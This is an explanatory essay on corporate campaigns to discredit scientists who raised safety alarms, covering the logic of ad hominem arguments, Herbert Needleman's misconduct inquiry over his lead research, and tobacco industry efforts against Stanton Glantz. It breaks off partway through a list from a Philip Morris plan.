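# Corporate campaigns to discredit scientists who raised safety alarms

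## How does discrediting a scientist differ from criticising a finding?

When a scientist reports that a product harms people, the company that sells it can dispute the evidence or attack the scientist. Suppose a study finds that a food additive damages the livers of rats. One critic writes to the journal that the study lacked a control group of rats that lived the same way but never ate the additive. Readers can check this claim, and if it is true, the finding is weaker no matter who the author is. Another critic writes to the author's dean that the author is dishonest. This accusation doesn't change the liver data, but the author could still lose a grant or spend a year answering questions, and people who hear about it may stop trusting the study.

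Criticising a finding means challenging its data, method or reasoning. A discrediting campaign is an organised effort to lower a scientist's standing so that a finding loses influence without anyone refuting it, and its sponsor profits if people ignore the finding. Companies and people working on their behalf have run such campaigns for decades. The fullest records concern lead, tobacco and Vioxx, a painkiller that the drug company Merck took off the market in 2004.

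These criteria exclude a lot of unpleasant behaviour. A bad-tempered reviewer who calls a rival incompetent is not running an organised campaign. Two professors may complain about each other for years without a sponsor who stands to gain. A company that hires statisticians to reanalyse an unwelcome study is organised and has money at stake, but the statisticians produce a rebuttal, which may be a good one. The definition does not depend on whether the finding or the accusation is true. A company can run a discrediting campaign against a scientist whose study is wrong, and an accusation made for money can be accurate.

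Real cases often combine the two. Matthes, Alebshehy and Gilmore (2023), in *They try to suppress us, but we should be louder*, collected the experiences of 29 tobacco control advocates and researchers. One researcher in Europe described a letter that a tobacco company published in response to a paper. The letter criticised the research and also called the author a bad researcher. The company's criticism of the research deserved an answer like any other.

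The letter to the dean has real counterparts too. *The ubiquitous experience of alcohol industry involvement in science*, an interview study, includes researchers' accounts of industry actors contacting their funders or universities, sometimes openly and sometimes covertly. One interviewee thought the purpose was "to make you appear a problematic person." Another recalled what amounted to an audit, in which an outside expert reviewed everything the team had produced. The team got through it, but the work slowed down.

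### When a person's character is relevant

An argument that targets the person who makes a claim, called ad hominem (Latin for "to the person"), is not always a fallacy, though introductory logic textbooks usually list it as one. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) describes a psychology experiment that used fictional criticisms, ranging from objections to a study's method to attacks on the scientist. In the experiment, a fictional Dr. Martinez reports that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. One critic says that Martinez had no control group. Other critics say that he fabricated data in this research, that he fabricated data in an earlier paper, that the powder's maker has paid him as a consultant for more than eight years, that his degree comes from a university with very low standards, or that his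 colleagues think him sloppy.

Fabrication in the foot powder research would discredit both the scientist and his finding, which would have no valid data to support it. Fabrication in an earlier paper is less direct evidence against the finding, since the foot powder data may be sound, but a reader who cannot inspect those data would be foolish to ignore it. The remark about the university is even weaker evidence against the finding.

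These cases differ in how much the reader has to take on Martinez's word. In *The Life of Samuel Johnson, LL.D*, Boswell recorded a conversation on this point from 30 May 1784. Sir James Johnston had said that he paid no regard to lawyers' arguments before the House of Commons, because they spoke for money. "Argument is argument," Johnson replied, and a listener has to reckon with a good one but may disregard testimony that somebody has bought. He credited Francis Bacon with comparing testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which has the same force even if a child shoots it.

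A scientific paper contains both argument and testimony. The step from a table of liver measurements to the conclusion that the additive is toxic is argument, and anyone with the table can test it. But readers rely on the author's testimony that the rats ate the stated dose and that nobody dropped the animals that spoiled the result. Bondy (2016) makes a similar distinction in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*. Listeners often accept an arguer's premises on trust, and evidence of dishonesty, incompetence or a vested interest is a good reason to withhold that trust. Bondy doubts that a personal attack can ever legitimately count against the inference from the premises to the conclusion. It follows that a scientist's character matters less as more of the work becomes public. Once the author has released the raw data, a critic can look for errors directly, and once other laboratories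 have repeated the experiment, the finding hardly depends on the author's honesty.

The philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career on arguments of this kind. Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, gives the bare form: this is a person of bad character, so nobody should accept this person's argument. Walton does not regard the form as faulty in itself. A lawyer who attacks the credibility of a witness under cross-examination is often behaving quite reasonably, since the witness is asking the court for trust. Everything depends on how the attacker can answer three questions:

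- How good is the evidence for the accusation?
- Does character matter in the kind of discussion under way?
- Is the conclusion that everyone should reject the claim outright, whatever else supports it, or only that this person's word should carry less weight within the total evidence?

The letter to the dean passes the first test if it names the pages of a laboratory notebook that do not match the published table, but fails if it says only that the author is known to be dishonest. A letter that identifies such a mismatch is a proper complaint of research misconduct (fabrication, falsification or plagiarism), and the university should look into it. Character is also relevant when a dean has to decide whether to investigate an employee, but much less so when a regulator who has the data must decide whether the additive is safe.

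The last of Walton's questions is the hardest for a discrediting campaign to answer. If the author cheated but five other laboratories found the same liver damage, the author's disgrace removes only one study, and the additive is still dangerous. Walton makes the same point with a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child who answers "you smoke yourself" raises a fair doubt about the parent's sincerity, but would be wrong to treat the advice as worthless, because the parent may have excellent evidence that smoking harms the lungs.

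Some philosophers think even Walton accepts too much of the textbook view. Hitchcock argues in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that the fallacy does not exist. On the standard account, a fallacy is a mistake in reasoning that is fairly common and tends to deceive. Hitchcock examined real personal attacks and found hardly any in which the attacker concluded that a claim was false because the speaker had a bad character. Some attacks raised a relevant doubt about the speaker's standing, and others just changed the subject.

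One of his examples comes from the Canadian House of Commons in 1970. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau said that a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. Hees, a member who had bought the plane for the government, said it could make the flight with the proper stops. Trudeau replied that it would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. Walton had interpreted this insinuation of drunkenness as an argument for not taking Hees seriously. Hitchcock interprets it as a joke that let Trudeau avoid admitting that Hees was right, and argues that a joke is not reasoning, so it cannot be a mistake in reasoning. Woods reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*. He argues that a personal attack raises a doubt about the other side's good faith, and that accepting this doubt is not a logical error as long as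 it stays provisional.

The disagreement matters less for corporate campaigns than it might seem, because Walton, Hitchcock and Woods all accept that a personal attack can raise doubt but cannot disprove anything. But Hitchcock's description fits much of the material better. *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food*, a review of the literature on such attacks, records critics who called researchers "zealots", "fascists" and "food police". It is hard to find an inference, good or bad, in such words. The problem is that they respond to a question about a product with an insult instead of an answer.

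Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

### Funding as a warning and as an excuse

A conflict of interest is a financial or personal stake that could bias someone's judgement. As Bondy argues, asking scientists to disclose theirs is legitimate because readers take much of any paper on trust, and money can affect the parts they cannot see, such as which results the author chose not to publish. Disclosure helps readers decide what to check more closely.

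Hitchcock reports that in 2005 Howard Barker, a Canadian government climate scientist, showed an audience a slide saying that people with much to lose from new policies backed almost all criticism of climate predictions. When someone asked what the audience should conclude, Barker answered that the critics had no scientific interest in the truth. Hitchcock later suggested to him by email that a charge like this usually serves as a warning to examine the opponent's argument very carefully. Barker agreed at once, and added that he had told the audience to note the quality of an author's citations as well as the author's affiliation.

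Barker's first and second answers show the difference fairly well. A warning to read carefully gives people a reason to open the paper. But a critic who names the funder without saying which measurement is wrong or which analysis is missing is using the funding as a substitute for an answer. A simple test is to assume that the author did take the money, then ask what a competent reader would expect to find wrong with the study and whether anyone has found it.

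The test applies to companies' critics as much as to companies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry uses the example of factory owners whose studies show that their pollution is within legal limits. People may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but the studies may still be sound. Someone who rejects Merck's trial data because Merck paid for the trial is reasoning the same way as someone who rejects a lead researcher's data because the researcher has testified for plaintiffs.

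Concealing the source of a criticism raises a separate problem. *Alcohol industry involvement in science*, a systematic review, recounts how the Portman Group, a British alcohol industry organisation, sought in the mid-1990s to pay five academics large fees for anonymous critiques of a major World Health Organization summary of the evidence on alcohol policy. The group's director complained that the book cited research selectively, but admitted to being "far from an expert." The plan targeted a book rather than a person, so it was not strictly a discrediting campaign. By Johnson's rule, a paid critique can still be right, since readers can check whether a book cites selectively. But because the critiques would have been anonymous, readers would not have known they had a reason to check.

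In *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, on the site Shaping Tomorrow's World, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky argues that critics should follow the same rules as scientists. If scientists must declare their interests, people who demand their data should too, and if scientists should register their analysis plans in advance, so should anyone who wants to reanalyse the results. Lewandowsky would like motives not to matter, since peer review can catch a bad reanalysis whoever wrote it. But he doubts that peer review is enough on politically contested subjects, where a bad reanalysis can create the appearance of scientific disagreement and delay regulation in the meantime.

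Lewandowsky was summarising a 2016 *Nature* commentary he had published with Dorothy Bishop. *Transparency much more complex*, a reply, called the commentary's framing simplistic and complained that its evidence consisted of testimonials from a narrow range of invited experts. That is a fair complaint about any claim that harassment is common, but it does not undermine the symmetry rule, which does not depend on how many scientists have been harassed.

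Scrutiny is hard to tell from harassment partly because people use the same tools for both. Universities have complaint procedures for good reasons, but Lewandowsky points out that people have used them to harass tobacco researchers. Public-records laws are another example. According to *The disinformation playbook*, the agrochemical company Monsanto directed open-records requests at scientists who had served on a World Health Organization panel. In 2015 the panel had judged Monsanto's herbicide glyphosate to be a probable carcinogen. Any one of those requests might look ordinary to the office that received it.

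### How outsiders learn of a campaign

Companies rarely announce plans to damage a scientist's reputation, so most of what outsiders know comes from documents they never meant to publish. Lawsuits are the richest source. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side must hand over relevant internal documents, and lawyers may question the other side's witnesses under oath. Documents also leak, and the Portman Group's offer became public because of a whistle-blower. Legislative committees can demand documents and call executives to testify, and some of Merck's files on Vioxx reached the public through the US Congress. Archives keep the documents available, including a large public collection of tobacco industry files at the University of California, San Francisco, most of which came from litigation.

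Documents of this kind are valuable because people wrote them for colleagues rather than the public. But a memo that proposes an attack does not prove that anyone carried it out. The lawyers who first search a company's files are looking for pages that will damage the company, and courts and settlements keep many other files sealed. Industries that have never lost a big lawsuit may therefore appear to have behaved better than they did.

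The other main source is testimony from the people involved, which has the same problem as before. Matthes and colleagues defined intimidation as "actions that make you feel frightened or threatened" and heard only from its targets. That approach suits a study of what intimidation is like, but it cannot establish what the companies intended.

*Shooting the Messenger*, a paper on research into attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), describes how opponents used misconduct allegations, the media and legal pressure against a researcher named LeFever. LeFever is the paper's first author, Gretchen LeFever Watson, although the passage refers to her in the third person. Her account may be accurate in every detail, but readers need to know that she is describing her own case.

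Several of the best-known cases have histories written by people involved in them. Herbert Needleman, who faced a misconduct inquiry over his research on lead, published his own version of the affair, and so did Claire Ernhart, one of the two psychologists who accused him. Stanton Glantz, a frequent target of the tobacco industry, co-wrote one of the standard books on the industry's internal papers. Anyone weighing these histories has to consider who wrote each one and which side of the dispute the writer was on.

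## How was Herbert Needleman accused of misconduct over lead, and what did the inquiries find?

Herbert Needleman (1927–2017) was an American paediatrician and child psychiatrist who spent most of his career studying what lead does to children. Doctors knew that a large dose could put a child in a coma, but they worried much less about small ones. Needleman told Pitt Med (2001), the University of Pittsburgh medical school's magazine, that in 1960 a child officially counted as poisoned only at 60 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood. A fifth of inner-city children had 40 to 50 micrograms, and doctors considered them normal. He saw no reason to assume that a substance that destroyed brains at one dose was harmless at a slightly lower one.

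Needleman needed a record of children's past exposure to lead. Lead leaves the blood, so a test at age four can miss what a child swallowed at two. It stays in bone, but nobody would have accepted bone biopsies on hundreds of healthy children. Baby teeth also store lead, and children shed them naturally. In Philadelphia, Needleman changed part of a $500 grant into silver half-dollars and traded them for teeth. His 1972 paper in *Nature* reported that inner-city children had more lead in their dentine, the hard tissue under the enamel, than suburban children did.

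Needleman's best-known study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979, when he was at Harvard. He and his colleagues collected teeth from Massachusetts schoolchildren who had no symptoms of lead poisoning. The laboratory received numbered teeth and did not know the children's histories, according to Environmental Health News' *Reflections upon the death of a hero*. Teachers assessed the children's performance at school. The paper compared 58 children with high dentine lead to 100 with low dentine lead. The high-lead group had an average IQ of 102.1 and the low-lead group 106.6. (Pitt Med puts the gap at five or six points.) The high-lead children also did worse on tests of language and attention. Among 2,146 children rated by teachers, those with more lead in their teeth tended to get worse ratings.

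A parent would not notice a loss of 4.5 IQ points in one child, but the loss matters more across a population. If IQ follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, lowering every child's score by 4.5 points raises the share who score below 70 from about 2.3 per cent to about 4.5 per cent.

Since nobody can ethically give children lead, the study could only compare children who had already absorbed different amounts. Such children may differ in other ways, such as their parents' income or education. Needleman's team adjusted for many of these differences, and much of the later dispute was about whether they had done it properly.

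Earlier lead researchers had also met hostility. Needleman (1992), in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, writes that the Lead Industries Association, a trade group, threatened the neurologist Randolph Byers with a million-dollar lawsuit after he suggested in 1943 that undiagnosed lead poisoning might explain some children's trouble at school. Needleman also says that the industry publicly vilified the geochemist Clair Patterson as a crank for saying that civilisation had raised people's lead burden a thousandfold. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* instead describes Patterson as highly respected and among the most prominent scientists to warn about lead in petrol. Needleman took the first story from Byers's memoirs and the second from Patterson himself, so both accounts come from the men who were attacked.

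### From a scientific dispute to a misconduct complaint

About six months after the 1979 paper, the International Lead Zinc Research Organization, an industry research body, began asking for Needleman's original data. He refused. He said he shared the data with any genuine scientist but would not give it to industry technicians, because he had seen them distort good data. His fear may have been reasonable, but the refusal hurt him because readers had to take some of his choices on trust and critics could suspect the worst about files they had never seen.

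One of those critics was Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University. In 1974 she had co-written a paper that linked lead to lower IQ in black preschool children on Long Island. In a 1981 follow-up in *Pediatrics*, she criticised Needleman's study and reported that the lead effect she had found earlier was no longer significant once the children reached first grade. Needleman replied that her paper still showed a significant link between school-age blood lead and IQ, which she attributed to chance. Shortly after the 1981 paper, the industry body began to fund her research.

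In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started to revise its standard for lead in air, and Needleman and Ernhart both took part. The EPA's 1983 review rejected Needleman's results and some of Ernhart's. Needleman reanalysed his data, the agency's policy office ran its own analysis, and in 1986 the agency reversed its position and accepted his conclusions. Needleman's article gives the impression that the agency's scientific advisers cleared his work in 1983, but the passage he presents as that verdict cites reanalyses from 1984 and 1985, so it must be later. The real sequence arguably does him more credit than his own version, because sceptical reviewers changed their minds after seeing new calculations.

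The dispute resurfaced in 1990, when the US Department of Justice asked Needleman to take part in a lawsuit over lead pollution at Midvale, Utah. The government was suing three companies under the Superfund law, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. The defence witnesses included Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, a University of Virginia psychologist who had sat on the EPA's review committee. To prepare for the trial, they spent two days in Needleman's laboratory examining his raw data. The case settled before trial, with $63 million for the clean-up.

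Scarr and Ernhart then wrote a long document accusing Needleman of unscientific behaviour. David Geneson, a lawyer at the Washington firm Hunton and Williams, forwarded it to the office that handled misconduct complaints at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded some of Needleman's research. Needleman says defence lawyers in several other lead cases also received the document.

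A complaint about statistical choices could reach a misconduct office because the federal rule was broad. According to the Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995), the rule covered faked data, plagiarism and "other practices that seriously deviate" from what scientists commonly accept. It excluded honest differences in interpreting data. In a lecture in October 1991, Scarr said she and Ernhart had reported Needleman because they saw "significant deviations from normal scientific practice", wording close to the rule's. She added that the data had been "massaged, to put it mildly."

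*Lead, Lies and Data Tape*, a *Newsweek* article (Begley, 1992), quoted a leading government fraud investigator who found a misconduct charge hard to believe if it came down to which statistical model was appropriate.

### The fight for an open hearing

NIH told the University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman had worked since 1981, to look into the complaint, and his dean informed him in October 1991. A three-member panel reported in December. It "found no evidence of fraud, falsification or plagiarism," but called his statistical model "questionable". It also objected to how he had chosen which children to include, though it blamed this on a "lack of scientific rigor" and not on misconduct. But the panel said it could not yet rule out misconduct by misrepresentation, and the university began a full investigation.

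Needleman asked the dean to put experts in epidemiology and behavioural toxicology on the Hearing Board, but the dean refused. Needleman also objected to two members, but both stayed on the board. One had served on many of the same professional committees as Scarr and often cited her work, and the other had run an environmental research centre at Ernhart's university.

The university planned to hold the hearing in private, as it always had. An administrator said this would "protect the process". Needleman replied that a process has no nervous system and that people are the ones who need protection. Closed hearings are supposed to shield the accused from publicity, but Needleman wanted the public there, and Scarr had already described the complaint in a lecture. The university's Faculty Assembly and its Senate both voted unanimously for an open hearing, and nearly 400 scientists signed a petition.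 Needleman also sued the university and NIH. Education Week reported in April 1992 that the university would break with its policy and open the hearing in response to the lawsuit.

Scientists, faculty and reporters filled the room on 13 and 14 April 1992, and Needleman cross-examined his accusers himself. Scarr now said only that she "had suspicions". Needleman asked whether she was certain that he had consciously picked cases while knowing how they would affect the result. She answered that he had had the opportunity, but said, "I don't know what you did." William Cooley, who chaired the board, asked Scarr whether she was saying that she had ample basis for suspicion but "no specific charges of misconduct", and she agreed.

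Ernhart declined to answer some questions. She had criticised Needleman's study in 1981 and read the printouts in 1990, so he asked whether she had concluded that it misrepresented the data before she had seen the data. She refused to answer on her lawyer's advice. Needleman chose these excerpts from the transcript, so they probably leave out his weaker moments. Still, it's hard to imagine what context would justify a misconduct complaint after one of the two complainants agreed that it made no specific charge.

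### The three scientific charges

The accusers said Needleman had failed to control properly for confounders, which are factors other than lead that differ between the groups and also affect their scores. The argument centred on age. Scarr, Ernhart and the university's first panel all said he should have used a model that included each child's age, and that the effect of lead would then have disappeared.

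Needleman pointed out that the IQ test already adjusts for age, since it scores each child against others of the same age. Ernhart replied that this was not sufficient. She was right in principle, because a seven-year-old in first grade may be repeating the year, so age can still correlate with IQ within a sample even when the test corrects for it in the general population. Needleman then asked whether she had put age into the model in her own 1981 paper. She called her study irrelevant, and his article notes that she had not included age. His question was effective cross-examination but did not answer her scientific objection, since leaving age out of her model did not justify leaving it out of his.

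Joel Schwartz, an EPA scientist who had won a MacArthur "genius" award for his research on lead, gave a better answer. He put age into the analysis explicitly and told *Newsweek* that he had found "essentially identical results." Schwartz was not neutral, since he worked for an agency that regulated lead and had built his reputation on the subject. But anyone with the data could check the accusers' claim, and his analysis contradicted it.

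The charge about how Needleman selected subjects was more serious because it concerned his honesty. Ernhart told Education Week that he had excluded data from about 100 children. Scarr alleged that he had looked at each child's lead level and IQ score before deciding whether the child was "in or out". A researcher who did that could produce almost any result, for instance by dropping high-scoring children from the high-lead group and low-scoring children from the low-lead group.

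At the hearing Needleman produced computer code from the start of every analysis. It kept a child only if the lead level was high or low, the child had no history of head injury or lead poisoning, and English was the only language at home. Ernhart did not recall seeing the code, although by Needleman's count it appeared 24 times in the printouts she had examined. Needleman wrote that it "proved conclusively" that he had fixed the criteria before the study began, but the code can't show when the rule was chosen. It does show that a computer applied one rule to every child, which is strong evidence against the child-by-child picking that Scarr described.

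Hugh Pitcher, an econometrician who had analysed the data while at the EPA, told *Newsweek* that the study's protocol included the reasons for exclusion and that the researchers had made the selection before they knew the children's IQs. Schwartz put the roughly 100 excluded children back into the analysis, along with other variables, and said that Needleman's conclusions remained valid. If he was right, the exclusions cannot have created the effect, whatever the reason for them.

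The accusers' remaining charge was that Needleman had run so many tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. If lead had no effect and a researcher ran 20 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 64 per cent. In his 1992 article, Needleman did not answer this charge separately. He said only that the EPA had dismissed similar criticisms and that such disagreements belong in journals.

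The pattern of Needleman's results is some evidence that they weren't due to chance. The EPA's advisers noted significant effects on overall IQ, verbal IQ and 9 of 11 items in the teachers' ratings. If the 11 items were independent and lead had no effect, the odds of 9 or more reaching significance would be about one in ten billion. The items aren't independent, since a teacher who calls a child easily distracted will often call the same child disorganised, so the true odds are much less extreme. But chance tends to produce scattered positive results, and nearly all of these were in the same direction.

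A related complaint was that Needleman had tried several statistical models and kept the one that showed the largest effect, which counting tests cannot settle. The university's first panel also suspected this, and a reader could not have ruled it out from the 1979 paper alone. The best safeguard is new data that the original author had no chance to influence, and Needleman told the university that other researchers had replicated his work more than 12 times.

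### What the inquiries found

On 20 May 1992, five weeks after the hearing, the Hearing Board unanimously found no evidence of scientific misconduct. Needleman's article ends its account there. Pitt Med, published by the university that had investigated him, adds that the committee called the conclusions from his data robust but told him to correct and clarify his published descriptions of some of his methods, and to make his complete data available to any interested scholar. That last instruction reversed the policy he had followed since the industry first asked for the data.

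The federal inquiry took longer. In May 1992 the government replaced NIH's misconduct office with the Office of Research Integrity, which reviewed the Pittsburgh case and announced its conclusions in March 1994. Sklaroff (1994) reported in *Health Column*, a news item in *Education Week*, that the office did not find Needleman guilty of misconduct. But it found that he had misrepresented details of how he conducted the research and had published graphs that plotted the results incorrectly, and it ruled that he should correct the errors in the journals concerned.

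Each side described this outcome in a way that suited it. The Alliance to End Childhood Lead Poisoning, an advocacy group Needleman had founded, wrote a summary for LEAD Action News' *Lead Industry Accusations Don't Hold Water* (1994) that put "No Scientific Misconduct" in a heading and said the office had "criticised a few methodological and reporting issues". Sklaroff opened by saying that Needleman had misrepresented his work in several journal articles, and mentioned the clearance two paragraphs later. Scarr wrote years afterwards that the investigators had found Needleman guilty of misrepresentation and that he had to retract papers. The first claim has some basis in the federal findings, but the second is wrong, since the journals published corrections and the papers stand.

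Critics also quote a harsher phrase, "deliberate misrepresentation". Sklaroff's report of the federal findings uses "misrepresented" without "deliberate", and Pitt Med's account of the university's decision uses neither word. The difference matters because an author can describe a procedure wrongly through carelessness or bad memory. Falsifying results would have been misconduct under the federal rule, but neither inquiry found that Needleman had done so. Investigators can conclude that a scientist knowingly made his methods sound tidier than they were and still decide that this fell short of misconduct. To judge the phrase, a reader needs to know which report it comes from and which part of the paper it describes.

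According to an obituary in *Valley News*, the investigators did not find that any errors had influenced Needleman's final conclusions. By 1992 the question had little practical importance. Schwartz told *Newsweek* that the EPA no longer used the 1979 study, because newer research had found effects at lower levels of lead.

The court case ended last, on 23 November 1994, when a federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed Needleman's challenge to the government's procedures for investigating misconduct. The citation for a $250,000 Heinz Award he later received credits him with having "won the right" to an open hearing for everyone who faces such charges. This is generous. Pressure from colleagues and a pending lawsuit helped him win an open hearing for himself, but the court did not make it a right for anyone else.

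### The accusers' side

In 1993 Ernhart, Scarr and Geneson published their own account. They argued that scientists have a duty to report signs of misconduct to the agencies that can examine them, and that they had acted as whistleblowers in reporting Needleman. They said that others had cut short their study of his data to keep their observations from coming out, and that what they saw left them with serious concerns.

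Some of this is reasonable. Two days is not long to examine the files of a large study, and a complainant who has lost access to the evidence will naturally sound less certain at a hearing. Needleman had refused for years to show his data to people he associated with the industry, so an ordinary letter to a journal might have achieved nothing. The investigators also found mistakes in his published work, including in graphs that might never have been corrected without the complaint.

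The accusers' case is weaker on the charge they brought. Poorly described methods and badly plotted graphs call for corrections, but Scarr had told an audience that the data had been massaged, and the investigators did not find that. The accusers did not accept the result. A later contribution from their side, *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges*, refers to investigations of "his scientific misconduct", as though misconduct had been established, and complains of Needleman's "sarcasm and innuendoes" about his investigators.

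The complaint about Needleman's manner has some basis. He named his article after the Salem witch trials, and he rarely mentioned his accusers without mentioning who had funded them. Their funding was a fair explanation of why they might be biased, but it did not answer the question about age.

### What is known about the industry's role

Needleman's accusers had documented financial ties to the lead industry. Ernhart acknowledged to *Education Week* that the industry's research body had given her about $60,000 a year in research funds for about six years. *Newsweek* reported that both women had testified for the industry. They got access to Needleman's data because they were working for the defence in a lead case. A law firm that had represented Du Pont and the Ethyl Corporation, which made leaded petrol additives, forwarded the complaint, and one of its lawyers sat beside the accusers at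 the hearing.

It is less clear who was paying for that lawyer. When Needleman asked Ernhart at the hearing, she refused to answer. According to his article, a newspaper reported the next day that a "trust fund" covered the accusers' legal expenses, and that neither woman knew who had contributed to it. Neither Needleman's article nor the press reports identify a donor. Lead companies are the obvious suspects, but the money could have come from others.

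Needleman inferred that the industry was behind the affair, and wrote that commercial interests could easily exploit the federal process to "cloud the consensus" about a poison. Other claims come from his admirers. *Remembering Herb Needleman* (Halpern, 2017), a tribute for the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes Richard Jackson, a former Centers for Disease Control official, as saying that "hired investigators" had snooped on him. The tribute gives no document or name to support this, though Jackson may well have had good reason to say it.

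By Needleman's own chronology, Ernhart criticised his study in print in 1981 and received industry grants afterwards. That order also counts against the simplest version of events, in which the industry paid her to attack him. The industry may have chosen to support a scientist who already agreed with it. That would still matter, because money can keep a sincere critic working, testifying and supplied with lawyers long after the argument would otherwise have died down.

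Whether this was a discrediting campaign depends on what happened between the law firm and its clients. The complaint was organised and attacked Needleman's standing, and lead companies stood to gain from it. A lawyer who gave the document to other defence teams would have helped them even if the charges failed, because a witness under investigation is easier to attack in front of a jury. The industry was certainly involved, and it is reasonable to suspect that it directed the affair, but no internal memo like the ones from the tobacco companies shows an executive ordering or paying for the complaint.

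### What a cleared scientist loses

Even without a finding of guilt, a misconduct complaint can take up years of a scientist's time. About two and a half years passed between the dean's notice to Needleman and the announcement of the federal conclusions. Needleman wrote that a case like his could keep a researcher from producing almost any science for long periods. He later said that he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending (Goodman, *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*).

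Goodman was writing about a survey, published by the Office of Research Integrity in 1996, of people who had been accused of misconduct and then cleared. The accused were cleared in about 70 per cent of the cases that came to the office's attention. Goodman interviewed ten of these scientists and physicians for *The Scientist*, and most of them said that the system was too ready to presume guilt and that the public still remembered the accusation after they were cleared. Ten interviews can't show how common such damage is, and people who feel badly treated may be more willing to talk. The clearance rate also doesn't show that most complaints are malicious, because a colleague can report a suspicion in good faith and be wrong.

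A misconduct complaint could still appeal to somebody who wanted to damage a scientist, because the accuser doesn't have to win. In 1994 the office received 185 initial queries, and 38 of them led to an inquiry or investigation. Once a complaint passes that screening, the university has to examine it, the scientist has to answer it, and opponents can truthfully say that the scientist is under investigation.

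Secrecy can make this worse. The office's policy was not to release the names of people it had cleared, and a federal appeals court upheld that policy in August 1994. The policy protects a scientist whose case never became public, but it is much less useful to someone like Needleman, whose accuser had already discussed the charges in a lecture hall.

Needleman tried hard to publicize his clearance, but some doubt remained even among people inclined to listen to him. The editor of *Pediatrics* had invited him to tell his story in the journal. In a note after the article, the editor wrote that the account had given him a clearer idea of the ordeal, "but I am confused." He added that Needleman believed the board had found him not guilty but that others might disagree, and he referred readers to the first panel's report.

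## How did tobacco companies go after researchers?

The tobacco companies' campaigns are much better documented than the Needleman affair. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) recounts that Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, received a few thousand leaked industry papers in 1994, and that millions more came out in 1998 under a legal settlement with 46 states. The companies had been attacking Glantz's work for several years before he received the papers.

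The fullest account of that campaign is *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009), which draws on about 500 industry documents. Glantz is both an author of the article and its subject, and he and Landman acknowledge that this leaves them open to accusations of bias. Readers can look up the invoices and memos in a public archive, but Landman and Glantz chose which ones to quote and sometimes had to infer how one event led to another.

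### Paid letters to journals

In May 1990 Glantz and his colleague William Parmley told a conference that second-hand smoke killed about 53,000 non-smokers a year, 37,000 of them through heart disease. *The New York Times* gave the research a full page. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm, sent the newspaper a two-page letter of complaint. When the editors didn't print it, several members of the Institute's secret Scientific Witness Program wrote in to protest without disclosing their membership.

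Glantz and Parmley published the research in the journal *Circulation* in January 1991. At first the industry replied in its own name. An R.J. Reynolds executive wrote to many newspapers and called Glantz a "back door prohibitionist", a line of attack that the company's public relations agency had found worked best with the public. After that the companies relied mostly on third parties, people and groups who acted for them while appearing independent. An industry intelligence organisation had already advised executives in a 1989 guide to discredit anti-smoking activists "ideally through third parties", according to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry surveillance of public health groups* (2002).

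Invoices show that consultants billed the Tobacco Institute for writing responses to the paper. Joseph Wu, a biochemist at New York Medical College, wrote three drafts of a letter to *Circulation* and faxed them to an industry law firm for suggestions. He did not tell the journal that he was a consultant for the Institute. *Circulation* rejected the letter, but the Institute still paid him $3,867. Another consultant, Larry Holcomb, charged $3,825 for a response, or 17 hours at $225 an hour. Walter Decker, a toxicologist, billed Holcomb $175 an hour for a separate letter, and Holcomb passed the bill to the Institute. *Circulation* eventually printed three letters criticising the paper, all generated by the industry, but only one disclosed this.

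Peter Lee, a British statistician, charged between $750 and $4,000 for each piece he wrote against Glantz's work. The biostatistician Nathan Mantel was a paid consultant to Philip Morris and billed the company $135,065 for work on second-hand smoke in 1991. In 1992 he published a critique of the *Circulation* paper in another journal, but the documents don't show that Philip Morris paid for it. A company lawyer reported that Mantel had offered to write a response for about $60,000 and that the company had declined "for budgetary reasons."

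Some of what the consultants wrote was ordinary scientific criticism. Holcomb objected that the studies behind the paper had failed to control for factors such as diet. This was a fair point, since people who live with smokers may also eat worse, and diet affects the heart. Decker complained that Glantz and Parmley had included studies in foreign languages, a strange objection because leaving them out would have meant ignoring relevant data. But readers who did not know who had paid for the letters could not judge how much the number of critics meant. Three scientists independently noticing the same weakness is some evidence that the weakness is real, but when one client pays for all three letters, their number mainly reflects the client's budget.

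### The Philip Morris plan

In 1994 Glantz won a three-year grant of $598,686 from the National Cancer Institute, the US government's cancer research agency, to study how state and local campaigning affects tobacco policy. Afterwards, Philip Morris staff drafted a document titled "Action Plan: Scientists", in which Glantz is the only researcher named. The draft mentions the Republican takeover of the House and Senate, so they must have written it after the November 1994 elections.

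The drafters complained that faulty studies got a lot of media coverage and little rigorous challenge. They wanted to raise the issue of scientists' "credibility and their integrity", and noted that scientists care a great deal about what their peers think of them. They proposed to:

- place critical letters in scientific journals;
- have third parties run advertisements about the flaws in a study, which would be "extremely embarrassing" to its authors;
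- write to a scientist's dean or department head to question the validity of the work;
- turn public funding of anti-tobacco research into a political issue;
- approach allies in Congress, especially on the committees that control budgets, without drawing attention to tobacco.

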